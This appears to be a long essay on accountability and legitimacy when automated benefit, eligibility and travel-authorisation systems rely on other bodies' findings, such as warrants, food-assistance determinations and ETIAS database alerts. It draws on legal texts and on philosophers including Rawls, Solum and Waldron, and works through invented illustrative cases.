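# Accountability and substantive legitimacy in automated decisions that rest on official findings

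## The question and the terms it needs

Many computer systems that grant or refuse benefits, licences and jobs rely on what a court, a police force or a registry has already decided about a person, rather than establishing the facts independently. Sometimes the earlier decision is wrong, concerns somebody else, or was never meant to answer the new question. The person affected can often appeal, ask for reasons or apply to change a record. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much these remedies can achieve when the underlying fact is in doubt.

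In an invented case, Tom Hallett misses a hearing over an unpaid fine, and a county court issues a warrant for his arrest. The police add the warrant to their register. Every night a computer at the state benefits agency compares that register with the agency's list of recipients. One night Hallett is on both, and his disability payment stops, although nobody at the agency has looked at the fine, the hearing or his circumstances.

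The warrant is a *finding*, which is an official body's determination of a fact or a person's status, made under that body's own rules and for its own purpose. The court is the *issuing body*, the benefits agency is the *using body*, and the stopped payment is the *later decision*. The police only keep the record here, though a record-keeper can add its own mistakes. The court's purpose was to get Hallett into a courtroom, not to decide whether he should have money for rent. A judge could sign the warrant in a minute, without hearing from him, because he was expected to appear next and explain himself.

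The finding's *force* is how much weight the agency must give the warrant. The law might require the agency to treat the warrant as conclusive, presume it true until Hallett rebuts it, count it as one item of evidence, or treat it only as a reason to inquire. The agency's computer treats it as conclusive.

### Three ways to be wrong

An *error in the finding* occurs when the issuing body's determination is false or out of date. For example, the clerk may have marked Hallett absent when he was sitting in the courtroom, or Hallett may have paid the fine last spring but nobody withdrew the warrant. An *error in the match* occurs when a finding is attached to the wrong person or record, as when the warrant is valid but names a different Tom Hallett with the same birthday. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives an example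 of this error from lending, where the public records a bank collects may belong to someone else with the applicant's name.

The remaining kind of error is harder to see in a file. Suppose the law behind the nightly check denies benefits to people who are fleeing prosecution. Hallett's warrant is valid, and it is his, but he lives at the address the agency has been writing to for six years. The finding that he has a warrant is true, but it does not show that he is fleeing, which is what the later decision depends on. This mismatch between a true finding and the question to be decided is an *error of fit*. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes police forces that use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, although many crimes never lead to an arrest and officers choose whom to arrest. In another of its examples, an assessor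 recorded that an amputee had no foot problems on a form that would determine whether the person got a state-provided caregiver.

Freiesleben and colleagues' notation makes the difference exact. Let *y* be what the decision-maker wants to know, *x* the true values of the facts it relies on, and *x̃* the values in its files. A decision is "normatively correct" if it agrees with *y*, and "epistemically correct" if *x* supports it. *x* supports a yes when the probability of *y* given *x* is above a threshold τ, which expresses how much risk of error the decision-maker has chosen to run. The actual decision uses *x̃* and an estimate of the probability. Both kinds of correctness are judged by the decision-maker's own principles, which may be bad.

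Their subject is machine-learned prediction, and the warrant check has no learned model, but the notation still applies. Errors in the finding and in the match make *x̃* differ from *x*. An error of fit is a gap between *x* and *y*, so it can occur even when *x̃* and *x* are identical, and correcting the files, however thoroughly, does not remove it. Hallett can challenge a wrong file with a document showing the mistake, but to challenge a poor fit he needs evidence that the file has no place for. Similarly, the student in Freiesleben and colleagues' example answers an accusation of cheating with handwritten notes and dated drafts.

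### Accountability and its parts

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the word's frequent use as a general term for good government, and it lets an observer check whether accountability is present.

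Bovens included consequences in his definition of accountability because the possibility of them, even if nobody ever imposes any, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are good at getting redress. Openness alone is not accountability, since an agency can publish everything it does without any particular forum examining it.

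Hallett's case involves two actors, the benefits agency and the court. An appeal tribunal can make the agency explain why it stopped the payment, but may have no power to ask the court why it issued the warrant. The agency can then give a complete and honest account of its own conduct, showing that it read the register correctly and applied the rule, without anybody having examined whether the warrant was right.

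*Traceability* is the ability to follow a decision back to the finding, the rule and the authority it rests on. If the agency's letter mentions only an "eligibility review", Hallett cannot know that there is a warrant or which court to call. In Bovens's scheme, traceability is part of the stage where the actor supplies information, and without it the later stages have little information to use.

*Contestability* is the affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, say this requires giving the person enough information to serve as a basis for demanding that the institution revoke its decision. They distinguish evidence that suffices to trigger a review from evidence that suffices to overturn the outcome, and require only the first. A receipt for the fine might get Hallett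 a review, but he might need a court order withdrawing the warrant to get his payment back.

Both Huang and Grote and Freiesleben and colleagues contrast contestability with *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Recourse assumes that the present decision is correct. An example is telling Hallett to go to court and clear the warrant, which is sensible advice if the warrant is his, but he has no warrant to clear if it is for the other Tom Hallett.

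Huang and Grote also distinguish contesting a decision from justifying the system that produced it. Justification concerns everyone the system affects, and the system's operators have to provide it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, wants challenges to lead to remedies that fix the rules as well as the individual outcome. The difference matters most for errors of fit, because a rule that treats every warrant as proof of flight repeats the same error across cases, while a clerk's slip affects one person. Under Huang and Grote's narrower definition, Hallett could win his own case without anyone asking whether the agency should use warrants at all.

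A successful challenge can also leave the underlying error in place. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which contestation fails. The person may get no reason, get a reason but no means of testing it, have evidence but nowhere to take it, or find a forum that has no standards for deciding who should win. In the fifth case, the person wins and a bureau admits the error but does not update its record. *Correctability* is the ability to change a wrong decision, and the wrong finding behind it, so that the error does not return. Suppose a sympathetic officer restores Hallett's payment after a phone call. The warrant is still on the police register, so the payment stops again when the computer repeats its comparison that night.

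To illustrate their remedy for bad data, Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because the bank's figure for her debts is out of date. They point out that the bank could simply show her the file and ask whether it is right. That works well when the file belongs to the bank. A benefits agency can also show Hallett the warrant, and he can say it is a mistake, but only the court can withdraw it.

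### Legitimacy, and what the law allows

An institution can answer for its conduct and still lack the right to decide. That right is roughly what philosophers mean by legitimacy, but social scientists use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the two senses. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe that it is. In the normative sense, it must meet some standard of justification.

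*Perceived legitimacy*, the descriptive kind, is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker is entitled to acceptance. Abiri writes about legitimacy in this sense and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis, because people ask whether the results are good and also who set the rules and whether they can challenge them.

The encyclopedia divides normative legitimacy mainly into procedural and substantive kinds. *Procedural legitimacy* is an entitlement to decide that comes from how the institution decides. The agency could claim it by pointing to its notices, its hearings and its use of the same check on everybody. *Substantive legitimacy* depends on the decision's content and grounds being sound. Hallett might concede everything about the notices and hearings and still object that a missed hearing is no reason to take away a disability payment. *When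 is automated decision making legitimate?* draws a similar distinction, borrowed from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, between two sorts of arbitrariness: applying a rule inconsistently, and consistently applying a rule that has no good reason behind it, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. Software that executes an existing rule can fix only the first sort.

Soundness may be necessary but not sufficient for a right to decide. A neighbour who guessed correctly that Hallett was ineligible would have no right to stop his payment. Stone and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* that writers on automated decisions regularly confuse the question of who is entitled to decide with public acceptance, or with accuracy, fairness or efficiency.

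Legal validity is a separate matter, and a decision has it if the decider had the power to make the decision and stayed within the law's limits. If a statute orders the agency to suspend anyone with a listed warrant, the suspension may be valid even though the warrant is a mistake, and may stay valid until someone with authority sets it aside. A well-founded suspension may still be invalid if the wrong official signed it. According to the textbook chapter, private companies are often legally free to decide for poor reasons or none.

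### Whether there is a right answer to miss

How far a good procedure can justify a decision depends partly on whether a right answer exists independently of the procedure. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three situations in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999).

In the first, several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. To get as much as possible, the cutter will make the pieces equal. Rawls calls this *perfect procedural justice* because there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. He thought it rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

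A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offence. But no set of rules guarantees that result. The court can follow the law, conduct the proceedings properly and still convict an innocent person. Rawls called this *imperfect procedural justice*.

*Pure procedural justice* has no independent standard for judging outcomes. Rawls's example is gambling. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. Rawls added that the bets must actually take place. Nobody can defend a distribution on the ground that fair bets *could* have produced it. This condition has some bearing on findings that one institution passes to another, because a conviction after a full trial rests on much more procedure than a warrant that a judge signed in a minute.

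According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, the procedures in the cake and trial examples are just because of the outcomes they produce, while the outcomes of gambling are just because of the procedure.

Decisions about eligibility normally belong with the trial. Whether Hallett is fleeing, what he earns and whether he has left the country are facts that exist before any agency asks about them, and even a careful agency can get them wrong. However, a legislature can define eligibility by the record itself, for example by barring everyone with an outstanding warrant, whether or not they are fleeing. The agency's decision then contains no error of fit, and the objection applies to the statute instead, though the agency can still match the warrant to the wrong Tom Hallett.

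The legal scholar John Morss disagrees with Rawls's classification and argues that pure procedural justice is the better model of what we want from criminal justice. Anyone who held that view strictly would have to count a conviction as correct whenever the trial was properly run, and could hardly call it doubtful. The view would still leave open whether the conviction settles the question another institution has to decide.

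### What "make up for" can mean

Suppose the agency now adds excellent safeguards to its warrant check: letters that name the warrant and the court, a quick appeal to a human reviewer, and a direct line to the court clerk. The claim that these safeguards make up for doubtful warrants could mean quite different things.

They may mean that the machinery removes the errors, which is a claim about quantities and easy to misjudge. Suppose the check wrongly stops 500 payments in a year, 100 of those people appeal, and 90 win. Ninety per cent is a high success rate for an appeal system, but 410 people are still without money the state owes them. Tests of records against the truth, error models and appeal statistics all bear on this claim, so long as someone asks about the people who never appealed. Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases over algorithmic decisions illustrates the problem. Among the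 resolved cases, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart says the gap is almost certainly due to selection effects, meaning that the cases that reach a court or regulator are unusual, and does not treat it as proof that access to evidence causes success.

Or they may mean that errors will remain but that the state may permissibly impose them. Every country that holds criminal trials will convict some innocent people, yet few people conclude that countries should stop holding trials. Philosophical argument has to settle whether the same reasoning covers an agency that held no trial and took over a finding that a court made for another purpose. An error count can supply a premise for that argument, since it matters whether one payment in a hundred is wrong or one in three, but it can't establish by itself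 which rate is tolerable. Court decisions show what a particular legal system permits, but they bear more weakly on what is morally permissible, mainly through the reasons judges give.

The third possibility is that the machinery gets people to accept the decisions. Experiments and surveys can test this directly, but they test only acceptance. Hallett might be satisfied after a courteous hearing and still be owed six months' money, while someone whose payment the agency rightly stopped may never accept the decision.

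Statutes and system designs show what a body that uses an official finding must do with it and where people can take a challenge. They therefore show the limits of what any remedy could achieve before anyone has tried it. Investigations of systems in use can provide evidence on all three meanings, because an investigator may find wrongly stopped payments, officials' reasons for tolerating them and complaints from the people affected. That evidence covers only the agency investigated.

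## How an official finding becomes an input to an automated decision

Hallett's warrant changed between the courtroom and the benefits agency. A judge decided a question by the court's standard of proof. A clerk recorded only the result, as a code, and left the reasons and doubts in the court file. The agency's computer attached the code to a person in its own records, a legal rule fixed how much weight the code had, and the payment stopped. Most reuse of official findings follows this route, and statutes, regulations and system designs set out much of it in advance.

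### From a decision to a code

Each body that makes findings has a standard of proof suited to its own work. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judge in Hallett's case needed far less proof, because a hearing was supposed to follow. When the benefits agency relies on the judge's finding, it accepts that lower standard without the hearing that was meant to compensate for it.

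The police register can record a warrant as "active", but it has no way to record that the clerk was unsure. In *Organizations* (1958), their book on how firms and agencies handle information, James March and Herbert Simon call this kind of loss *uncertainty absorption*. It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. March and Simon didn't consider it a malfunction, since no large organisation could work if everybody had to read everything. But the person who receives the conclusion can rarely check it, and has to rely mainly on confidence in the source. They also saw that it gives power to whoever does the summarising, because everyone further along treats the summary as fact.

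Suppose the register holds 1,000 warrants, 800 from a careful court and 200 from a careless one. The careful court's warrants are sound 95 per cent of the time, and the careless court's 60 per cent of the time. An audit would find that 880 of the 1,000 are sound and report that the register is 88 per cent reliable, but that figure is wrong for both courts. Because both courts' warrants are listed only as "active", the agency treats a warrant with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong the same as one with a 5 per cent chance. Adding the court's name would let the agency tell them apart. A digital credential, which carries the issuer's electronic signature, would prove which court issued the warrant but would not recover the judge's reasons.

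### From a code to a person

The code must then be matched to the person it concerns, and the philosopher John Searle's account of institutional facts is useful here. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle gave such facts the general form "X counts as Y in context C". A printed piece of paper counts as a banknote in the United States, and a signed order counts as a warrant in Hallett's county. The powers that come with a status depend on people collectively accepting it, not on the physical make-up of the thing or person that has it.

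No examination of Hallett would reveal that he has a warrant. Searle observed that people solve this problem with indicators of status, such as passports and uniforms. The agency's computer has only the register entry, and it decides whom the entry applies to by comparing names and birthdays. If it picks the wrong Tom Hallett, examining that man will not reveal the mistake.

Searle's account also helps explain why Hallett can't clear a mistaken warrant on his own. Proof that he was in the courtroom gives him a reason to ask the court to withdraw it, but doesn't end the status by itself.

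One status can also be a condition for another. In Searle's example, only a citizen can become president of the United States, and citizenship is itself a status that another rule confers. Reusing an official finding works the same way. One rule makes a signed order count as a warrant, and a benefits rule then makes a person with a warrant count as fleeing prosecution. The court applied the first rule without considering the second, so an error of fit can arise when the second is applied. Searle's account describes how institutions work and doesn't settle whether the benefits rule is a good one.

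### How much force the code has

If the warrant is *conclusive*, the agency must stop the payment when it sees one, and six years of letters to the same address are irrelevant. If the law *presumes* that a person with a warrant is fleeing, the payment stops unless Hallett shows otherwise, so it matters a great deal how long he has to respond, what counts as proof and whether he is paid in the meantime. If the warrant is *one item of evidence*, an official has to weigh it against the letters. If it is only *a reason to inquire*, the payment continues while the agency finds out whether he has gone anywhere. The choice among these four determines whether Hallett, the agency or nobody has to establish whether he is fleeing.

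Conclusive force also makes a decision easy to automate, and in some countries it affects whether automation is lawful. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparison of several legal systems, notes that since 2017 Germany has allowed fully automated decisions only where no discretion is involved. A legislature that wants to automate a decision therefore has a reason to make the finding conclusive, regardless of the finding's quality. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, doubt that discretionary and non-discretionary decisions can be clearly separated, because programmers usually have to interpret the law before writing the software.

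Michigan once ran a real version of the check that caught Hallett. But many programmes reuse findings to give people something, and the arguments for those programmes are strong.

### The case for reuse

If an agency does not reuse another agency's finding about a family's income, the family generally has to fill in another form and find its payslips again so that a second official can repeat the check. Some families make a mistake on the second form, and some never send it. Reusing the finding saves families the trouble and saves the state the cost of a second investigation. It also prevents two agencies from giving the same family two different incomes. The agency that did the first check may know more than the second one could find out.

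Reusing another agency's finding concentrates errors on fewer people but does not necessarily reduce their number. Suppose two agencies each get a family's income wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of each other. If both investigate, 9.75 per cent of families get at least one wrong decision, including 0.25 per cent who get two. If the second agency copies the first, 5 per cent of families get two wrong decisions and the rest get none. The total number of wrong decisions is the same. Reuse reduces that total only if the first agency is more accurate than the second would have been, and by enough to outweigh any new errors from matching a finding to the wrong family or using it for a purpose it does not fit. Copying also removes disagreements between the agencies that could have revealed an error.

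### Express Lane eligibility

In the United States, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program cover children in low-income families. Many eligible children aren't enrolled, although their families have already proved their income to another programme, often food assistance. In 2009 Congress let states use those programmes' findings, an option called Express Lane eligibility. Dorn (2009), in *Express Lane Eligibility and Beyond*, set out the policy choices open to states and presented automated enrolment as a way to help eligible children get covered.

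Under the statute, a state "may rely on a finding" from an approved agency, despite "any differences in budget unit, disregard, deeming or other methodology". The *budget unit* is the group of people whose income counts. Food assistance generally counts people who buy and cook food together, whereas Medicaid mostly follows the family's tax return, so a mother's boyfriend may be in one unit and not the other. A *disregard* is income that a programme leaves out, and *deeming* means treating one person's income as available to another. Food assistance also deducts part of a high rent, which can make a family look poorer than it would under Medicaid's rules. Congress therefore knew that a correct food assistance finding could differ from the result of Medicaid's own test, and it accepted that mismatch in advance.

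The state can use the other agency's finding to settle a point in a child's favour, but if the finding would make the child ineligible, the state has to decide the matter itself through its regular procedures. If the other agency's income figure means that the family must pay a premium, the state has to tell the family that a regular evaluation might lower the premium, and how to request one. The state also still has a separate duty to verify citizenship.

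To find out how often this went wrong, Congress required each state to mark the children it enrols by this route with a code, put a sample of them through a full eligibility review each year, and take corrective action if the error rate is above 3 per cent. The 3 per cent is the error rate the law tolerates, not a measured rate. The code is well designed for traceability, because without it nobody could separate the borrowed findings from the ordinary ones and work out their error rate.

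### Free school meals

*Direct certification* applies the same idea more strongly to school meals. Federal law requires states to certify children in households that receive food assistance for free meals "without further application". State agencies compare the food assistance rolls with school enrolment lists, and a child who is on both gets free lunches, because the food assistance finding is conclusive in the child's favour. If the comparison misses a child, the family can still send in the ordinary form, though it may have to pay for some weeks of lunches.

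Health coverage programmes and schools also share findings. The federal Medicaid statute, in the edition published by GovInfo (2010), lets a state agree with its school-lunch agency on procedures for children on Medicaid whose family income is no more than 133 per cent of the poverty line. The ordinary limit for free meals is 130 per cent, so a family at 132 per cent could qualify through Medicaid but not through the school's own form. The drafters apparently accepted this small mismatch to keep the rule simpler.

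Reuse probably lowers error here. Parents state their income on the school form without attaching proof, and districts normally verify only a small share of the forms, while the food assistance office asks for documents. The US Department of Agriculture's studies of certification accuracy have found fewer errors among directly certified children than among those who applied on paper. But receiving food assistance is itself a legal ground for free meals, so a child whose mother got food assistance by mistake can still count as correctly certified. The lower error rate is therefore good evidence that the matching and paperwork are accurate, but weaker evidence that the food assistance office got the income right.

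### The Dutch base registers

The Netherlands has made reuse a general duty for public bodies. It keeps base registers of people, addresses, businesses, vehicles, incomes and other things, and designates some of their contents as authentic data. Under the law on the register of persons, a public body that needs an authentic fact about someone must take it from the register, and the resident generally doesn't have to supply it again. For instance, when a municipality records a woman's address, the bodies that decide her benefits and taxes have to use that address.

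The duty has exceptions, so the register's entries are closer to a presumption than to conclusive proof. An agency doesn't have to use a fact that the municipality has marked as under investigation, that the agency itself has reported as doubtful, or that would prevent it from doing its own job properly. An agency with reasonable doubt about an authentic fact must tell the municipality, which then looks into it. Any correction applies to every agency that uses the register. Of all these designs, this one does the most to send doubts back to the issuing body, whereas Hallett's benefits agency had no duty to report doubts to the court.

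The duty to report doubt, though, depends on someone having a reason to doubt. An official who talks to the woman may learn that she moved out in May. A program that reads her address from a field can't detect the error, because a wrong address looks just like a right one. The rule that residents needn't repeat themselves makes this worse. It spares people tedious form-filling, but each form was also a chance for somebody to notice that the answer no longer agreed with the register. The duty was probably easier to fulfil when more officials had such chances.

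### ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System, or ETIAS, is a pre-travel check for people who don't need a visa to enter the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine controls at their shared borders. It is not yet running, so only its design can be studied. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* quotes the EU's notice that the system is "currently not in operation". *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) reported in mid-October that no launch date had been announced and that a start in 2026 was unlikely.

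To get a travel authorisation, a traveller will fill in a form online and pay €20. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which created the system, a central computer compares the form with the EU's databases on borders, visas, asylum and policing, with data from the EU police agency Europol, and with Interpol's records. If nothing matches, the computer issues the authorisation without an official looking at the case, but only an official can refuse one. An application goes to officials if there is any match, called a *hit*, or if the applicant declares certain facts, such as a recent conviction for a listed offence.

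Hits will be common if the matching is loose, and it may be. *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which amended the scheme, counts a partial match between the form and a record as a hit, and leaves the European Commission to define how close the match has to be. Staff at a central unit then have 12 hours to decide whether the record really concerns the applicant. If it plainly doesn't, they delete the hit, and unless there is another one the computer issues the authorisation. If it does, or if they still aren't sure, the case goes to a national unit in one of the member states. What happens next depends on what the computer found, as the 2018 Regulation sets out:

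| What the national unit has in front of it | What it must do |
|---|---|
| An entry ban in the Schengen Information System (SIS), the shared database of police and border alerts | Refuse |
| A travel document that SIS lists as lost, stolen or invalidated | Refuse |
| A travel document that Interpol lists as lost, stolen or invalidated | Assess the risk and decide |
| An alert that the applicant is wanted for arrest | Assess the risk and decide |
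| A record of overstaying or of a refused visa | Assess the risk and decide |
| A match with a statistical risk profile | Assess the individual case, and never decide automatically |
| An objection from another member state whose data caused a hit | Refuse |
| An objection from Europol, where its data caused a hit | Decide, and record reasons if it issues the authorisation |

A finding's force depends as much on who made it as on what it is. A report of a stolen passport is conclusive if it comes from a member state through SIS, but is one item of evidence if it comes through Interpol. An entry ban has more force than an arrest warrant. This makes sense because an authority that imposes an entry ban has already decided that the person should stay out, which is roughly the decision to be made in ETIAS, while a warrant concerns a different question. Similar reasoning applies to convictions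 under the 2021 amendment. If the applicant has a flagged conviction but no entry ban, the national unit must give particular consideration to the absence of a ban.

Lucía, an invented applicant, lives in Buenos Aires and wants to visit a friend in Lyon. Two years ago Austria recorded an entry ban against her in SIS. Because only Austria's data caused the hit, Austria's national unit handles her application, even though she is going to France. The unit has to refuse it, and the rule on refusal does not let it consider her claim if she says the ban rests on a mistake. A narrow exception allows a permit limited to particular countries. Her one advantage is that the country that refused her is also the one that can withdraw the ban.

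Suppose that Lucía is married to a Spaniard who lives in Lyon. EU law gives stronger rights to the families of citizens who move between member states, and in her case the national unit must find out why Austria imposed the ban. If the reason was a risk of illegal immigration, the unit must ignore the ban. This is a rare case of a law requiring the body that uses a code to check the reasons behind it, and it shows that such checks are administratively possible. The drafters required the check where the applicant had a stronger legal claim to enter.

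ETIAS handles doubt differently depending on what the doubt is about. Doubt about whether the record belongs to the applicant leads to more checking. Reasonable and serious doubt about the applicant's own documents or statements leads to refusal under Article 37 of the Regulation. If there is doubt about whether there is enough reason to refuse, the consolidated text on Eurlexa (2021) allows the unit to issue the authorisation with a flag for the border guards. For most travellers, ETIAS has no comparable way to take account of doubt about whether an entry ban was justified.

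Article 38 requires that a refused traveller receive a notice that names the national unit, states which of the listed grounds applied and explains how to appeal. Under the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, the official must pick the ground from a menu, but the form also has a box for facts and reasoning. How much Lucía learns about the ban will depend largely on what the official writes there. The appeal takes place in the country that refused her, under its law. Since the 2021 amendment, she can see her application file during the appeal, within the limits of data protection rules. The chapter on data protection also gives her rights to see and correct what the system holds about her.

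Corrections can also pass between systems automatically, to some extent. A refusal normally stays on file for five years. If the alert behind it is removed sooner, the system must delete the file within seven days, at least for family members like the married Lucía, whose rules state this explicitly. An earlier refusal never automatically leads to another, but it counts as a hit and triggers a manual review. Deleting the file spares her that review next time, though she still has to apply again. A new entry ban takes effect faster, because SIS notifies ETIAS and the national unit must revoke any authorisation she already holds.

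### Intended force and actual force

A statute is very good evidence of the force a legislature meant a finding to have. Statutes are enough to establish, without a survey, that Medicaid may not reject a child based on a food assistance finding alone, or that an entry ban requires refusal of an ordinary ETIAS application. A statute can also rule out a remedy. If the national unit has no power to review the basis for a ban, a faster appeal or a clearer letter won't give it that power, and Lucía has to take her case to whoever imposed the ban.

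Officials may have limited opportunity to use their discretion. Under the ETIAS rules, a national unit must assess an overstay and decide within 96 hours of the application, unless it asks the traveller for more documents. Galetta and Hofmann argue that an official who relies on automated preparation often has no practical way to search the databases again by hand, and ask whether the official would have time even if it were possible. Disagreeing with the computer takes extra work, so a finding that the law treats as one item of evidence could become close to conclusive even if the law stays the same.

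Remedies can weaken in the same way. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, conclude that the remedies in ETIAS and the EU's visa database may look complete but prove insufficient on closer examination. They note that a decision can be hard to trace when many authorities contribute to it, and that applicants outside the EU have trouble finding a lawyer. The board advising on fundamental rights in ETIAS seems to have anticipated some of these problems. Riehle (2025), in *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, reports that the board issued guidance on giving clear reasons and access to files, which national authorities were then studying. Ferrari Zumbini gives a starker example from China, where a 2021 law grants people access to information about automated decisions, but no citizen is known to have obtained such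 information in court about a public authority's algorithm.

Once ETIAS starts, the central unit will have to report regularly on false hits, and the system will have to log who handled each case, what they decided and why. Those reports should show how often the computer attached an alert to the wrong traveller. Because the central unit checks only whether the details match, they won't count alerts that were attached to the right traveller but should never have existed. To find those, someone has to check the official finding behind the alert against the facts, as investigators later did with the UK's child benefit check and the checks on American voters.

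## Arguments that a fair procedure can justify a decision that may be wrong

Every legal system requires some people to put up with wrong decisions, and several philosophers and legal scholars think it can be entitled to do so if the procedure was good enough. Most of them had in mind a single institution that both finds the facts and acts on them. When a benefits agency acts on a court's warrant, there are two procedures, and a good one at the agency may not make up for a poor one at the court.

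### Why obey a mistaken judgment?

Lawrence Solum's article *Procedural Justice* (2004) asks why someone who has lost a civil case, and knows the court got it wrong, should obey the judgment for any reason other than fear of enforcement. A correct judgment gets its authority from the law it applies, but a mistaken one can't, because the law, properly applied, would have favoured the loser. Solum concludes that if mistaken judgments bind anyone, the reason must lie in the procedure. He also thinks some mistaken judgments are inevitable, since no affordable set of rules could prevent them all.

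He tests three models of a just procedure. The *accuracy model* holds that the best procedure gets the right answer most often. But courts deliberately protect some wrong answers. Appeal judges usually leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone unless they are clearly wrong, and the loser generally can't reopen a finished case, even with good evidence. Accuracy is also ambiguous. A deadline for bringing claims can make courts more accurate overall, because the evidence is fresher, but it also defeats a sound claim that arrives a day late.

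The *balancing model* weighs accuracy against the burden of achieving it. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Solum agrees that such burdens matter, but points out that an overall error rate can obscure who bears the errors. In his example, a procedure errs in 20 per cent of cases, with half the errors against plaintiffs and half against defendants. Its replacement errs in only 15 per cent of cases, but always against plaintiffs, so it may be less fair even though it is more accurate. The warrant check is similarly one-sided. It can stop payments but never start them, so every mistake it adds is against a recipient.

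On the *participation model*, a procedure is fair if the people affected can take part, and any outcome of a fair procedure is just. Solum rejects this as a complete account because litigants, unlike gamblers, don't choose to be involved, and even the fairest trial can reach the wrong result if the court never sees a crucial piece of evidence. But he thinks a chance to take part is necessary.

Someone who had no chance to speak can always object that the court may have missed a fact or a legal point through no fault of theirs. A chance to speak removes that objection, even if the person doesn't use it, and gives them a part in making the result. For Solum, the chance must come before the decision is final, and what the person says must be able to affect it. He imagines a secret court that convicts only the guilty but never lets them attend, and he still finds it unfair, though he admits that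 some readers may not.

The economist Louis Kaplow suspects that people who complain about not being heard are mostly upset that they lost. Solum agrees that a hearing is worthless if it can't affect the outcome, but argues that its value isn't limited to improving the outcome. In his final theory, the right to participate takes priority, and the system must then be as accurate as possible within limits that include cost. A hearing therefore doesn't excuse an error that could have been avoided at little cost. Solum wrote about civil courts, so applying his theory to automated benefits decisions extends it.

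### Taking part in which decision?

Hallett can tell the agency's appeal tribunal that he is a different Tom Hallett, and the tribunal can restore his payment. If he says instead that he was in the courtroom when the clerk marked him absent, the tribunal may reply that it has no power over warrants. In that case, his participation on that point cannot affect the result. Solum compares such participation to Wittgenstein's wheel that turns without moving anything else.

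A defender of the agency can reply that Hallett doesn't need a second hearing about the warrant because the court is the place to challenge it. This is often a good reply. In an invented example, a jury convicts Joan Tranter, a bookkeeper, of stealing from the residents of a care home. She had a lawyer, a four-day trial and an appeal. When a licensing computer reads the conviction and cancels her licence to work in care, she has already had a full chance to deny the theft. It would be strange for the licensing board to hold a second trial, which would probably be worse than the first.

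Hallett has had no such chance, since the judge signed the warrant before any hearing. Solum's theory allows this because it requires participation only for final and binding decisions. But the agency uses the warrant before the hearing, and Hallett's rent is due in the meantime. The order was acceptable because it was provisional, but it now has effects that may be hard to undo, such as an eviction.

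The person also has to know what is at stake. Suppose Tranter had faced only a charge of petty theft and had pleaded guilty by post to avoid losing a day's pay, and nobody had mentioned her licence. Solum treats a chance that someone passed up as equivalent to one they used, because the choice was theirs. Tranter did choose not to contest a small fine, but it is much harder to say that she chose not to defend her career. A legislature could fix this by requiring courts to warn defendants, before they plead, that a conviction may affect their licences.

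A warning wouldn't fix an error of fit. The court will hear Hallett on whether he missed the hearing, and the agency will hear him on whether he is the man named in the warrant. Neither will hear him on whether he is fleeing, which is the question the benefits law is supposed to depend on. Both hearings may therefore be fair, and he may still lose his payment. Participating in the issuing body's process is enough only if that body decided the question on which the later decision depends.

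An entry ban comes closer to meeting this condition, since the authority that imposed it has already decided roughly the question that an ETIAS application raises. Lucía has little reason to complain that ETIAS won't examine the ban again if Austria told her about it and let her contest it. She has strong reason to complain if Austria imposed it without her knowledge, but the rule on refusal treats both cases the same way.

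### Disagreement and the vote

The agency's defender can also reply to the complaint about fit that the legislature, in which Hallett has a representative, decided that a warrant is enough.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people sincerely disagree about justice but still need common rules. They can't agree to follow whichever rule is right, because they disagree about which one that is. A majority vote lets them settle on a rule by giving every citizen's opinion the same weight. Those who lose may still think the law unjust, but if they ignored it they would be giving their own opinion more weight than their neighbours'. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), adds that people are fallible and tend to notice their own interests more than other people's. A government must therefore treat them as equals in a way they can see,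 as it does when it gives them an equal vote. Christiano also argues that a majority loses its authority if it takes away some people's votes or basic liberties, because that authority depends on the equality it has destroyed.

This is a good argument about the rule, because citizens can reasonably disagree about whether people who run from prosecution should receive benefits, and whether the savings from skipping individual inquiries justify the mistakes. But it is a poor argument about whether Hallett was in the courtroom, since the public has no opinions on that question that deserve equal weight, and the usher's evidence should count for far more than a popular vote. Waldron would probably agree. His later essay, *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), argues that applying a rule to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal, because the person has a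 point of view and the tribunal has to attend to it.
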